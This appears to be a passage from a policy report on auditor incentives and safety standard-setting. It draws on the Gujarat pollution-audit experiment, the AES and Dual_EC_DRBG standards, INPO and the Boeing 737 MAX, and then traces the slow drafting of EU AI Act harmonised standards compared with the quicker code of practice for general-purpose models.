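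For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change these incentives. Of the 473 plants subject to this type of audit around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, they randomly assigned 233 to new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones.

For plants in the treatment group, the researchers picked each auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and usually leave a small profit. Independent engineering colleges visited unannounced to remeasure a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit. Auditors knew that their readings could be remeasured.

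In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, while keeping the average at 45,000 rupees per audit. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' readings earned 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just under the limit, presumably because such readings attracted less attention from the regulator. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors' readings at the control plants averaged 0.30 standard deviations below the colleges' measurements, and the new rules closed 50% to 70% of that gap.

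Some audit firms worked for both groups of plants at once, and these firms reported more truthfully for the plants under the new rules. So the improvement did not come from honest auditors replacing dishonest ones.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed both groups and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at treatment plants than at control plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, which fits the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for extreme violations. After 8,627 inspections of plants in the sample between 2008 and 2011, the regulator took 4,269 actions, ranging from warning letters to orders cutting off the electricity. Honest audits might have changed little if plants had not feared that the regulator would act on them.

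Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. If they had only raised auditors' pay, plants could still have offered them bribes. If they had only added return visits, auditors would still have won business by being known as lenient. A non-experimental comparison suggests that the accuracy bonus in the second year helped on its own.

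The experiment also did not show how a permanent system would work. Plants and auditors had only two years to find ways around the rules. The researchers raised the money for the central fund, so the study did not test how plants would react to a levy. Under the new rules, an audit cost about 21,000 rupees more than before, plus the cost of the return visits.

Studies of credit ratings suggest that the problem is not limited to Indian pollution audits, although they lack the random assignment of the Gujarat experiment. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang, which found that at one rating agency, an internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid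 agency probably had more business to lose.

Even so, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. When the US Congress tightened the rules on company audits in 2002, three former heads of the financial regulator testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

### How far these findings apply to AI developers

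A consensus committee on AI safety testing would probably face the kind of delay Simcoe measured, because a test that holds up a release can cost a developer a lot of money. His estimates don't show how long that delay would last, because most companies at the IETF wanted some standard to exist, while an AI developer may prefer none.

A committee could shorten the delay somewhat by publishing a test as experimental, letting laboratories try it, and debating endorsement later. The IETF did this with a proposal for managing network congestion, whose ideas later returned as a candidate standard. But the IETF's unendorsed papers still took 595 days on average, or about 20 months, so most of the delay remains even without the commercial conflict.

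The evidence on penalties is more worrying for AI, because safety frameworks resemble the original Responsible Care. Each company chooses its own limits and largely reports on its own progress. The small number of AI developers could help. King and Lenox note that in a small group, one or two members may care enough about the shared benefit to contribute more than their share. The public can also tell five AI companies apart more easily than hundreds of chemical firms, so each AI company has more of its own reputation to protect.

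But a small group has trouble punishing its members. If an association of five developers expels one, it loses a fifth of its membership, and perhaps its most dangerous member, so the threat of expulsion is not very credible. The penalty would have to come from a government or large customers.

The law required members and non-members of Responsible Care to report the same chemicals in pounds, and without those reports King and Lenox could not have shown that the programme was failing. AI has no comparable unit for measuring danger, so a voluntary AI programme could fail just as badly without anyone being able to show it.

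Government surveillance should matter for AI companies as it did for polluters, but regulators would have less information to work with. Short and Toffel's results suggest relaxing scrutiny only for firms with good records, and most AI developers have short records or none. Inspectors also need to be able to recognise violations, and a missing test log is much easier to recognise than a test that was not thorough enough.

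AI regulators could copy some of the Gujarat reforms now, but others depend on better measurement. A public body could choose the auditor and pay it from a levy on developers, even if there are few developers. Choosing auditors at random, however, requires a pool of competent ones. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, and probably far fewer organisations can test a frontier model well.

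Repeating audits at random would work poorly with so few firms. Suppose five developers each release three models a year and a public body repeats 20% of the audits. It would repeat about three audits a year, and each developer would have a 51% chance of having none of its audits repeated. With only 15 results, the public body also couldn't look for suspicious clusters just below a limit, as the researchers did in Gujarat. It would have to repeat every important test, which is affordable when there are only 15.

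The accuracy bonus is the hardest part to copy. In Gujarat, the auditors and the colleges used the same technology and procedures, so a consistent gap between their readings was good evidence of careless or dishonest work. But two honest teams testing an AI model can get different results because they word the prompts differently or allow a different number of attempts. Paying auditors to match the second team would reward them for guessing its methods. Until a standard fixes those choices, public bodies would do better to pay auditors a flat fee and publish both sets of results.

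## Four cases from cryptography, nuclear power and aviation

Averages across thousands of drafts or factories show which incentives matter, but they reveal little about how a particular rule succeeds or fails between the first draft and the final check. Four well-documented cases show this in more detail, with one success and one failure for each route.

| Case | Who wrote the rule | Who checked | Time taken | Outcome |
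|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Encryption Standard | NIST, from a competitor's design | Outside cryptographers, then NIST | 59 months | Worldwide use |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | The NSA proposed it, then an industry committee and NIST adopted it | NIST, relying on the NSA | About a year at NIST, after seven years in committee | Withdrawn over a probable trapdoor |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Nuclear utilities | The institute's inspectors, with a public regulator behind them | About nine months | No major US nuclear accident since |
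| Boeing 737 MAX | The US aviation regulator | Largely Boeing employees | About five years | Two crashes, 346 deaths |

The times are not strictly comparable, because the nuclear utilities took nine months to found an organisation, while approving the 737 MAX aircraft took five years.

### NIST's open competition for a cipher

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. The US government's first public encryption standard, the Data Encryption Standard of the 1970s, used 56-bit keys. There are about 72 quadrillion (2^56) such keys, and by the mid-1990s a well-equipped attacker could try them all. In *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten writes that the National Security Agency (NSA) advocated the short key and that he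 knows of no technical reason for it. The NSA helps protect US government communications but also intercepts other people's, so it can benefit from weak encryption. However, it had also strengthened another part of the cipher against an attack that academics discovered only later.

NIST announced on 2 January 1997 that it would develop a replacement. It asked the public what criteria to use, held a workshop in April and issued a formal call for designs in September. Each design had to work with keys of 128 bits and longer, and the winner had to be royalty-free worldwide. In August 1998 NIST published fifteen candidates, from teams in twelve countries, and invited everyone to attack them.

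*Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2000) describes how the attacks informed the choice. Ciphers of this type repeat a scrambling step, called a round, many times. Attackers who cannot break the whole cipher try a version with fewer rounds. If they can break seven rounds out of ten, for example, the other three are a rough measure of the safety margin. The measure is rough because a shortened cipher is a different cipher, but a small margin is still a bad sign because attacks never become less effective over time.

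NIST cut the field to five finalists in August 1999. During the second round it received 136 sets of public comments, and researchers submitted 37 papers for a conference in April 2000. Nobody reported an attack on the full version of any finalist.

A team of NIST staff then made the decision without a vote. The team considered scoring each cipher numerically but rejected the idea, because people disagreed about the weights and a last-minute formula would have looked unfair. Instead it made an overall judgment that put security first. It also turned down requests to add rounds to some of the ciphers, partly because the change would have made much of the performance testing obsolete. On 2 October 2000 it chose Rijndael over entries from IBM, RSA Laboratories and others. Rijndael's designers were Joan Daemen, who worked at a company called Proton World International, and Vincent Rijmen, who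 worked at a Belgian university.

The competition seems to have worked because NIST had no entry of its own and the best critics, the competing teams, had a reason to look for weaknesses in their rivals' designs. In Farrell and Simcoe's model, participants hold out because winning is commercially valuable, and the royalty rule reduced that value. NIST could act as the model's neutral participant with a deadline, and it could choose much better than at random because it had about two years of public analysis to read.

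The process was slow. NIST published the standard on 26 November 2001, 59 months after the announcement and almost fourteen months after choosing Rijndael. The delay did less damage than it might have because users could strengthen the old cipher by applying it three times in a row. The standard has since been widely adopted. According to NIST's *AES Development*, the government's testing programme had validated more than 5,700 implementations by 2020.

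### A random-number standard with a probable trapdoor

While the competition was running, X9, an industry committee that writes standards for financial services, was working on methods for generating random numbers. Computers derive secret keys from such numbers, so an attacker who can predict them can defeat most of the encryption that depends on them. The NSA proposed one of the methods, Dual_EC_DRBG, and NIST included it in one of its own standards in 2006.

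The method uses two published points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, and a secret number s that changes at each step. The generator multiplies Q by s and outputs most of the bits of the result. It also multiplies P by s to get the next secret number. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from s×Q to s. But if whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = d×Q, they can guess the few missing bits of an output, recover s×Q and multiply it by d. Since d×(s×Q) = s×(d×Q) = s×P, this gives the next secret number, and from it all later output. The smallest version of the generator held back only 16 bits, so a computer could easily try all 65,536 possibilities.

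The NSA supplied the points P and Q. Members of the X9 committee, including NIST, knew by 2005 that these points could conceal a trapdoor. In 2006 researchers showed that the random-number generator's output was measurably biased, which should have disqualified it. Holding back more bits would have removed the bias and, as it turned out, also made the trapdoor impractical. The NSA told NIST that this fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted that.

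NIST let users generate their own points but advised them to use the NSA's, which a product had to include to pass the government's validation tests. More than 50 validated products implemented the method. Two researchers presented the trapdoor at a major cryptography conference in 2007, but NIST kept the method in the standard. It did not advise against using it until September 2013, days after the press published documents from Edward Snowden about an NSA programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption.

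NIST's director then asked for an outside review. The NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology appointed seven experts, who had to report separately because US law on advisory committees barred them from issuing a joint finding. One of them, Felten, concluded that NIST "failed to exercise independent judgment but instead deferred extensively to NSA". NIST had no specialist on its staff at the time in elliptic curves, the branch of mathematics that the method uses, and its few cryptographers were busy with other parts of the standard. Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at Leuven, reports that NIST staff asked in 2004 where the points came from and were told that the NSA had said not to talk about it.

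The reviewers differed over intent. Felten thought it highly likely that the NSA had built a trapdoor. Steven Lipner of Microsoft saw no clear sign of a deliberate attempt to weaken the method, although he found plenty wrong with the process. Preneel called NIST negligent but said he lacked the documents to tell whether it was complicit. The best diagnosis may be that of NIST staff, who said they had asked whether a trapdoor existed when they should have asked whether to approve a method that could have one.

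By Felten's timeline, NIST began its standard in 2005 and published it in 2006. It could move that fast because it took over much of a text that the X9 committee had been drafting since 1998. Felten points out that such committees work by compromise and will often accept a proposal that has one determined backer and seems harmless. NIST was supposed to apply its own judgment to the committee's text, but it adopted much of it without doing so.

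Deferring to a better-informed party works only if its aims are close enough to one's own. The NSA knew far more than NIST about elliptic curves, but its interception work gave it a reason to want a flaw that only it could see. The committee therefore advised NIST to hire more experts and make sure it could reject the NSA's advice. The same dependence could arise in AI, where the NSA has a role in classified tests of models.

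### Nuclear utilities that inspect one another

The Three Mile Island reactor accident in Pennsylvania happened on 28 March 1979. A representative of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) recalls, in a transcript published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), that many in the industry saw the need for such a body in April and May. By August the utilities were planning regional meetings to organise it, according to a memo by Mattson (1979), who led the NRC's own study of the accident's lessons and supported the plan. INPO opened in December.

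INPO writes performance objectives for running a plant and sends teams to check whether each plant meets them. According to *Overview of INPO and its programs*, it also searches the industry's operating records for early signs of trouble and warns the other plants. Responsible Care began without such teams, although chemical companies' reputations also suffered from one another's accidents. So a shared reputation is probably not enough to explain why INPO did better.

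Utilities also had financial reasons to support INPO. Mattson reported that they were exploring a mutual insurance plan that would probably require INPO membership. Devanney, a commentator who much prefers INPO to the NRC, writes that a US plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He adds that federal law made nuclear plants in effect one another's insurers, so each had a financial stake in how the others were run. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that insurers still use INPO's practices as a reference when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

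Safe operation can also pay for itself. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Research at MIT in 1998 found that INPO's work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. A utility therefore gets much of the benefit of its own compliance, unlike the firm in the earlier example that bore 1% of the damage from a cyberattack.

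The public regulator still mattered. Joseph Rees's history *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without persuading its owner to reform. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then pressed the company's leaders for change, and top executives left. The NRC also leaves some oversight of operator training to INPO. Similarly, FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, works under a public agency.

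INPO's contribution to the safety record is hard to separate from the NRC's, because the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. NRC chair Ho Nieh told Camacho that INPO's reviews were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", but he is not impartial. He was working at INPO, on loan from a utility, when President Trump nominated him to the NRC in 2025, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*.

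INPO may also be losing influence over the industry. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, Camacho found only one in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Most of the newcomers have never built a reactor and have not seen the savings that persuaded the utilities. Nieh has cited the industry's strong safety culture in support of plans to reduce the NRC's inspections. If INPO needed the regulator's backing at Peach Bottom, this is a risky time to reduce them. A safety body founded by today's leading AI developers could have similar trouble with companies that enter later.

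### Boeing employees as the government's inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules for US aircraft, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking. Under a system the FAA adopted in 2005 and applied to Boeing in 2009, Boeing selected and managed the employees who acted on the FAA's behalf. The 737 MAX is therefore a case where industry failed to check an aircraft properly against a public rule, and it is more relevant to independence than to lead time.

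Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX in January 2012. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically, based on readings from a single sensor. During testing, Boeing increased how far one activation could move the horizontal tail from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both aircraft crashed.

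The House transportation committee's investigation, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond to a false activation within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew of this, and none told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the company's FAA representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

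An international panel of aviation regulators convened by the FAA reported in October 2019 that the agency knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. Concealment was only part of the problem. The House committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour. Congress had also pressed the agency to delegate more, in a law the president signed about three weeks before the first crash.

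Congress changed course in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but gave the FAA a say over which individuals a large manufacturer may appoint. The act prohibited supervisors from interfering with those employees' work and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also review the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical system before letting a company certify it, a requirement that responds directly to the four-second assumption.

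But the employees still work for Boeing. An expert panel created by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had restructured the unit, but managers could still retaliate through decisions on pay and furloughs. In the Gujarat experiment, by contrast, researchers stopped the plants from choosing or paying their auditors.

### Does openness matter more than who is in charge?

The two cryptographic cases suggest that openness to outside scrutiny may matter more than which body is in charge. NIST was in charge both times. It succeeded when it published everything and invited attacks, and failed when it adopted a text from a committee whose drafts outsiders could not easily see.

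But Dual_EC_DRBG was open enough for outsiders to identify both the bias and the possible trapdoor. NIST consulted the public on its draft, yet the standard stayed in force for seven years. Public comment achieved little because NIST did not have to answer it. Lipner found that NIST had handled objections informally, with no clear record that anyone resolved them.

INPO fits this idea least well. It shares each plant evaluation with the plant's owner but not with the public, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO reports it had received. This secrecy may help, since operators have less reason to hide mistakes from inspectors who will not publish them. INPO's inspectors are well informed, their industry suffers if they miss something, and the NRC can close a plant. The cryptographers who attacked the AES candidates were also well informed and had reasons to find faults,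 and NIST could act on what they found. At Boeing, the people who understood the problem worked for the company, and the agency that could stop the aircraft did not understand it.

The choice between public and industry control can still matter. The oil industry also had a private body with deep expertise, the American Petroleum Institute, and the US government adopted many of its standards as regulations. But the institute was also the industry's main lobbyist. In its 2011 report, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill recorded an industry representative's complaint that the institute's safety standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator". Between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers died at more than four times the rate in US waters as in European waters, even though many of the same companies operated in both. The commission wanted the industry to set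 up a body like INPO to supplement government oversight, and Morse, a British rail safety specialist, considers the word "supplement" the key to the idea.

These cases cannot show how often either route fails, because they were chosen to include two successes and two failures. Whether a case counts as a success also depends on when it is judged. The same 2011 commission called the FAA's use of engineers employed by companies such as Boeing "a good example" of government and industry sharing experts, and Dual_EC_DRBG was still an approved standard that year. A report written then might have listed both as successes. INPO's record would look very different after one serious accident.

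The hazards were also better understood than those of AI. Anyone who can read encrypted data faster than by trying every key has found a weakness in the cipher, and others can repeat the attack. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) says AI standards have been slow to arrive partly because there is no agreed definition of AI, which makes it hard to agree on measures. It also notes that the technology changes quickly and that its risks depend on how people use it. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it would double almost fifteen times during a process as long as the AES competition.

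NIST's method could still work for AI if the entries were tests and the rounds were much shorter. A public body could invite designs for a test of dangerous cyber capability, publish them, and pay rival teams to build models that have the capability but still pass the test. As with the ciphers, the teams' failure to beat a test would not prove that it can't be beaten.

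## The record of AI standards written under a government mandate

Since 2021, governments in Europe and North America have ordered several texts on AI. Of those finished, the slowest took more than four times as long as the fastest. The table shows the time from the decision to produce each text to the date people could use it. For comparison, it includes ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation, which no government ordered.

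| Text | Decision | Usable text | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's Generative AI Profile | Executive order, 30 October 2023 | 26 July 2024 | 9 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | AI Act published, July 2024 | July 2025 | 12 |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Act of Congress, 1 January 2021 | 26 January 2023 | 25 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Committee project, around 2020 | December 2023 | about 3 years |
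| EU standard on quality management (EN 18286) | Commission request, May 2023 | July 2026 (legal effect October 2026) | 38 (41) |
| EU standard on cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | The same request | January 2027 (forecast) | 44 |

NIST's staff and the chairs of the EU code could finish their texts without a vote by outsiders, and they took 9 to 25 months. The consensus committees took about three years or more, and the Commission's order did not make the European committee noticeably faster than ISO/IEC's.

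The comparison is a little unfair to the European committee. The Commission made its request before the EU had finished the AI Act, so the drafters spent 14 months working towards a law that could still change. The quality-management standard took 24 months from the Act's publication, twice as long as the code. NIST's profile was also easier to write, because it extended a framework NIST had already published.

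### From request to legal force

The harmonised standards cover "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes software for screening job applicants, judging creditworthiness and running critical infrastructure. EN 18286 is the first of these standards to complete the process, so its dates show how long each step took.

The process began in May 2023, when the European Commission formally asked CEN and CENELEC, two bodies that bring together Europe's national standards organisations, to write the standards. According to the Commission, the standards cover ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. JTC 21, a joint technical committee that the two bodies founded in 2021, was given the drafting. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists five working groups in the committee. National standards bodies appoint the experts. Commission officials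 attend meetings and explain the law, but they do not draft or vote.

A finished draft goes to public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body. The enquiry on this draft began on 30 October 2025, according to its catalogue entry, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*. National members then hold a formal vote. The vote on this draft closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and the standard was adopted on 12 July, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

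Adoption alone does not give a standard any effect under the AI Act. The European Commission must first check the standard against the Act and its own request. The Commission says its checklist covers whether a standard leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether others can reproduce its tests. The Commission cannot rewrite the technical content, but it can refuse to cite the standard in the Official Journal.

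The European Commission cited EN 18286 in October 2026, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). A company that follows the standard is now presumed to conform to the AI Act's article on quality management, and a regulator who disagrees has to prove that the company does not. A member state or the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

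Of the 41 months from request to citation, a little over 29 passed before drafting ended and the public enquiry opened. That was longer than NIST's entire framework took. The enquiry, the vote and the work between them took about eight and a half months, and the Commission's assessment and citation took about three.

### Why the drafting took so long

The original deadline was April 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation by JTC 21's secretariat. The date then slipped. Kroet's *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed* gives August 2025 as the due date and reports that CEN-CENELEC expected to finish in 2026. A second request from the Commission moved the deadline to August 2026, when the first high-risk duties were due to start. Even if the committee had met that deadline, companies would have had no time to adopt the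 standards.

The secretariat blamed technical complexity, the time consensus takes, and the large number of experts who had never drafted a standard. Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and follows the committee's work closely, describes the committee in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* as unprecedented in size, with hundreds of experts from 35 countries.

In another article, Smith writes that one cause is the Act's call for standards in areas where no state of the art exists, which better organisation could not fix. Yet the European Commission wrote in its 2025 request that the standards should reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Drafting faster would not help a committee if, for example, researchers do not yet agree on how to measure a system's robustness.

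Adopting the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 would have saved JTC 21 years, but the Commission judged it unsuitable for the Act's quality-management duty because the two differ in their objectives and in what they mean by "risk". ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. If a company's recruitment software unfairly rejects older applicants and nobody notices, the company may face little risk to its own objectives, but the applicants have still been harmed.

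JTC 21 also declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO/IEC, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024). JTC 21 then had to produce texts that satisfied the Commission. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, two months before the original deadline, and found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

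These explanations come mostly from people involved in the process, who may find it easier to blame complexity than their colleagues' commercial interests. Simcoe's internet data suggest that such interests can add four to eight months. Outsiders cannot easily make a similar estimate for JTC 21 because its working documents are private. Long delays are also common elsewhere in European standardisation. Smith mentions a revision of the cement standard that has taken more than a decade, and suggests that AI is harder to standardise than cement.

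### The shortcut of October 2025

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each draft for information and final comments. If a draft did well enough in its public enquiry, the two bodies would skip the formal vote and publish it.

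Critics could reasonably object that this weakens consensus, since experts have less influence commenting on a nearly finished text than helping to write it. Smith reports heated debates within the committee over working methods, participation rules and governance, and sees a tension between meeting the deadline and reaching broad agreement on sound standards. CEN-CENELEC replied that the working groups would still see every draft and the enquiry would remain open to everyone.

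Skipping the vote also means that errors found during the enquiry can remain in the published standard, because CEN-CENELEC said that JTC 21 would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. A critic could show that a bias test gives wrong answers, and the test could still be published. If the Commission cited the standard, companies could rely on the faulty test until a revision. NIST's handling of Dual_EC_DRBG had a similar weakness, because outsiders found the problem but nobody had to answer them.

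The Commission could prevent this by refusing the citation. It also planned to assess the draft of every requested standard earlier, before the enquiry, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). That should catch legal gaps sooner, but the assessors would not yet have the public's comments.

It is too early to say how much the shortcut harmed quality. EN 18286 seems not to have used it fully, since the catalogue records a formal vote on the standard. At the beginning of December 2026, EN 18286 was the only main standard with a recorded citation.

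| Subject | Standard or draft | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited in October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Submitted to enquiry in May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Enquiry opened on 7 May 2026, publication forecast for 12 January 2027 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Under development |
| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | Under development |
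| Bias | prEN 18283 | Under development |
| Quality of datasets | prEN 18284 | Under development |

The dates for risk management and cybersecurity come from CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *prEN 18282*. An undated Portail Qualité list, compiled after EN 18286 appeared, gives only the general status of most of the other standards, so some may have reached enquiry.

CEN-CENELEC did not name the six delayed drafts in its announcement. If they included the ones on risk management and cybersecurity, the drafting group got both to enquiry within seven months. That would be quick compared with the 29 months before the first enquiry, although the group started from existing drafts.

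EN 18286 was completed before the standards on bias and computer vision. This may be because it specifies how a company should organise its work, which needs little new science, while the others need reliable measurements. But lack of science can't explain every delay, since the draft on keeping logs was also still unfinished, and logging is fairly well understood.

### Late standards postpone the law

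*European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) draws on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI applications, including Mistral and Helsing. It calls harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance with the EU AI Act. A company can comply in other ways, but without a harmonised standard it has to work out for itself what a regulator will accept.

EU lawmakers therefore postponed the duties. An amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to apply. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that duties for uses such as recruitment moved back 16 months to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices moved back 12 months to 2 August 2028. In the regulation's recitals, lawmakers attributed the postponement to the late standards and to delays in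 setting up national authorities, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

A late standard can therefore do much more harm than it does in the economic models, where society loses only the benefit of having the standard. Here society also lost 16 months of binding duties, including some that companies could have met without a European standard.

This gives a company that dislikes the duties a reason to welcome a slow committee, though there is no public evidence that any company deliberately stalled JTC 21. The Commission had proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards, which would have rewarded further delay up to a final date. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. Further delay now deprives companies of their easiest way to comply, so they have more reason to finish the standards.

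Companies may still have little time to adopt the standards. If the cybersecurity standard appears in January 2027 and the Commission takes three months to cite it, as it did with EN 18286, they will have less than eight months before the December deadline.

### Why the code of practice was quicker

For general-purpose models, the Commission appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs and invited companies, academics and civil society groups to take part. About a thousand participants joined. The drafting took a little over nine months, from the first plenary on 30 September 2024 to the final code on 10 July 2025, and the chairs published three drafts between November and March.

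Having many participants therefore doesn't make delay inevitable. The code probably had more participants than JTC 21, but none could block the text. Its chairs also didn't sell AI models, so winning an argument presumably had less commercial value.

The AI Act also gave the chairs a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, which they missed by ten weeks. The duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August, and if the code was not ready by then or was inadequate, the Commission could write common rules itself. A company that blocked the code would have faced the same duties with less guidance, or rules it had less chance to shape. In Farrell and Simcoe's model, a deadline of this kind can shorten a dispute.

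The Act gives the Commission a similar power over high-risk systems, letting it write "common specifications" when harmonised standards are late or inadequate. But the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to use this power at that stage, though it might reconsider if the finished standards were deficient. The power puts little pressure on the standards committee if the committee doesn't expect the Commission to use it.

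Most leading Western developers signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. The Commission could not fine providers until 2 August 2026, so companies that signed in the first year faced later enforcement but no immediate threat of a fine.

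Writing the code quickly had drawbacks. The code lacked the presumption of conformity, left the acceptable level of risk to each developer, and contained wording that needed explanation later. One commitment requires developers to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking risk, to give the people responsible enough money, staff and computing power, and to promote a "healthy risk culture". In October 2026, 15 months after the code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gave a legal interpretation of that commitment and a detailed checklist for part of it.

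The phrase "healthy risk culture" would probably have trouble passing the Commission's checklist for harmonised standards, which includes clear wording and objectively verifiable requirements. Still, developers had a usable text and could begin work while researchers clarified the details. Frontier models change quickly, so an imperfect code in July 2025 was probably more useful than a precise standard two years later.

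### Who sits on the committee

The public knows who chaired the code of practice, but it is harder to find out who writes the harmonised standards. JTC 21's working documents stay within the participating bodies. Its online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. Under the code of conduct, experts also need consent to reveal one another's identity or affiliation.

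Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominated the standards work, and it wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes, and to make consultants name their clients. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025).

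The Commission answered that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The Commission had no official statistics, and the figure came from a questionnaire by the committee's own inclusiveness group. The figure does not settle the argument, because an independent consultant may have AI companies as clients and a head count does not show who does most of the drafting.

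Some smaller interests hold influential positions. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer association ANEC has experts in every working group. But these organisations have modest budgets. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation €366,000 for all their standards work, of which AI is a part.

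The complainant wanted rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude companies that build AI systems and so deprive the committee of expertise it needs. That is a good argument against banning experts with conflicts but a weak one against disclosure, because an engineer can name her employer and keep her seat. The Commission also said somebody would have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN-CENELEC's business model. The two bodies sell standards, and a list of experts' employers seems unlikely to reduce those sales.

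CEN and CENELEC pointed to their internal rules and the public enquiry. They also said they had done more than usual to inform people about the AI work, with a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter that had about 500 subscribers. Outsiders can use these to follow the committee's progress, but not to find out who proposed a particular clause.

The law on disclosing records of how standards are drafted is unsettled. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing finished harmonised standards, which form part of EU law. The Commission argued that this does not extend to drafts, minutes or lists of participants. In April 2026, the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, noted in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the court had not decided that point, and asked for a meeting to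 explore what the Commission could require of the standards bodies.

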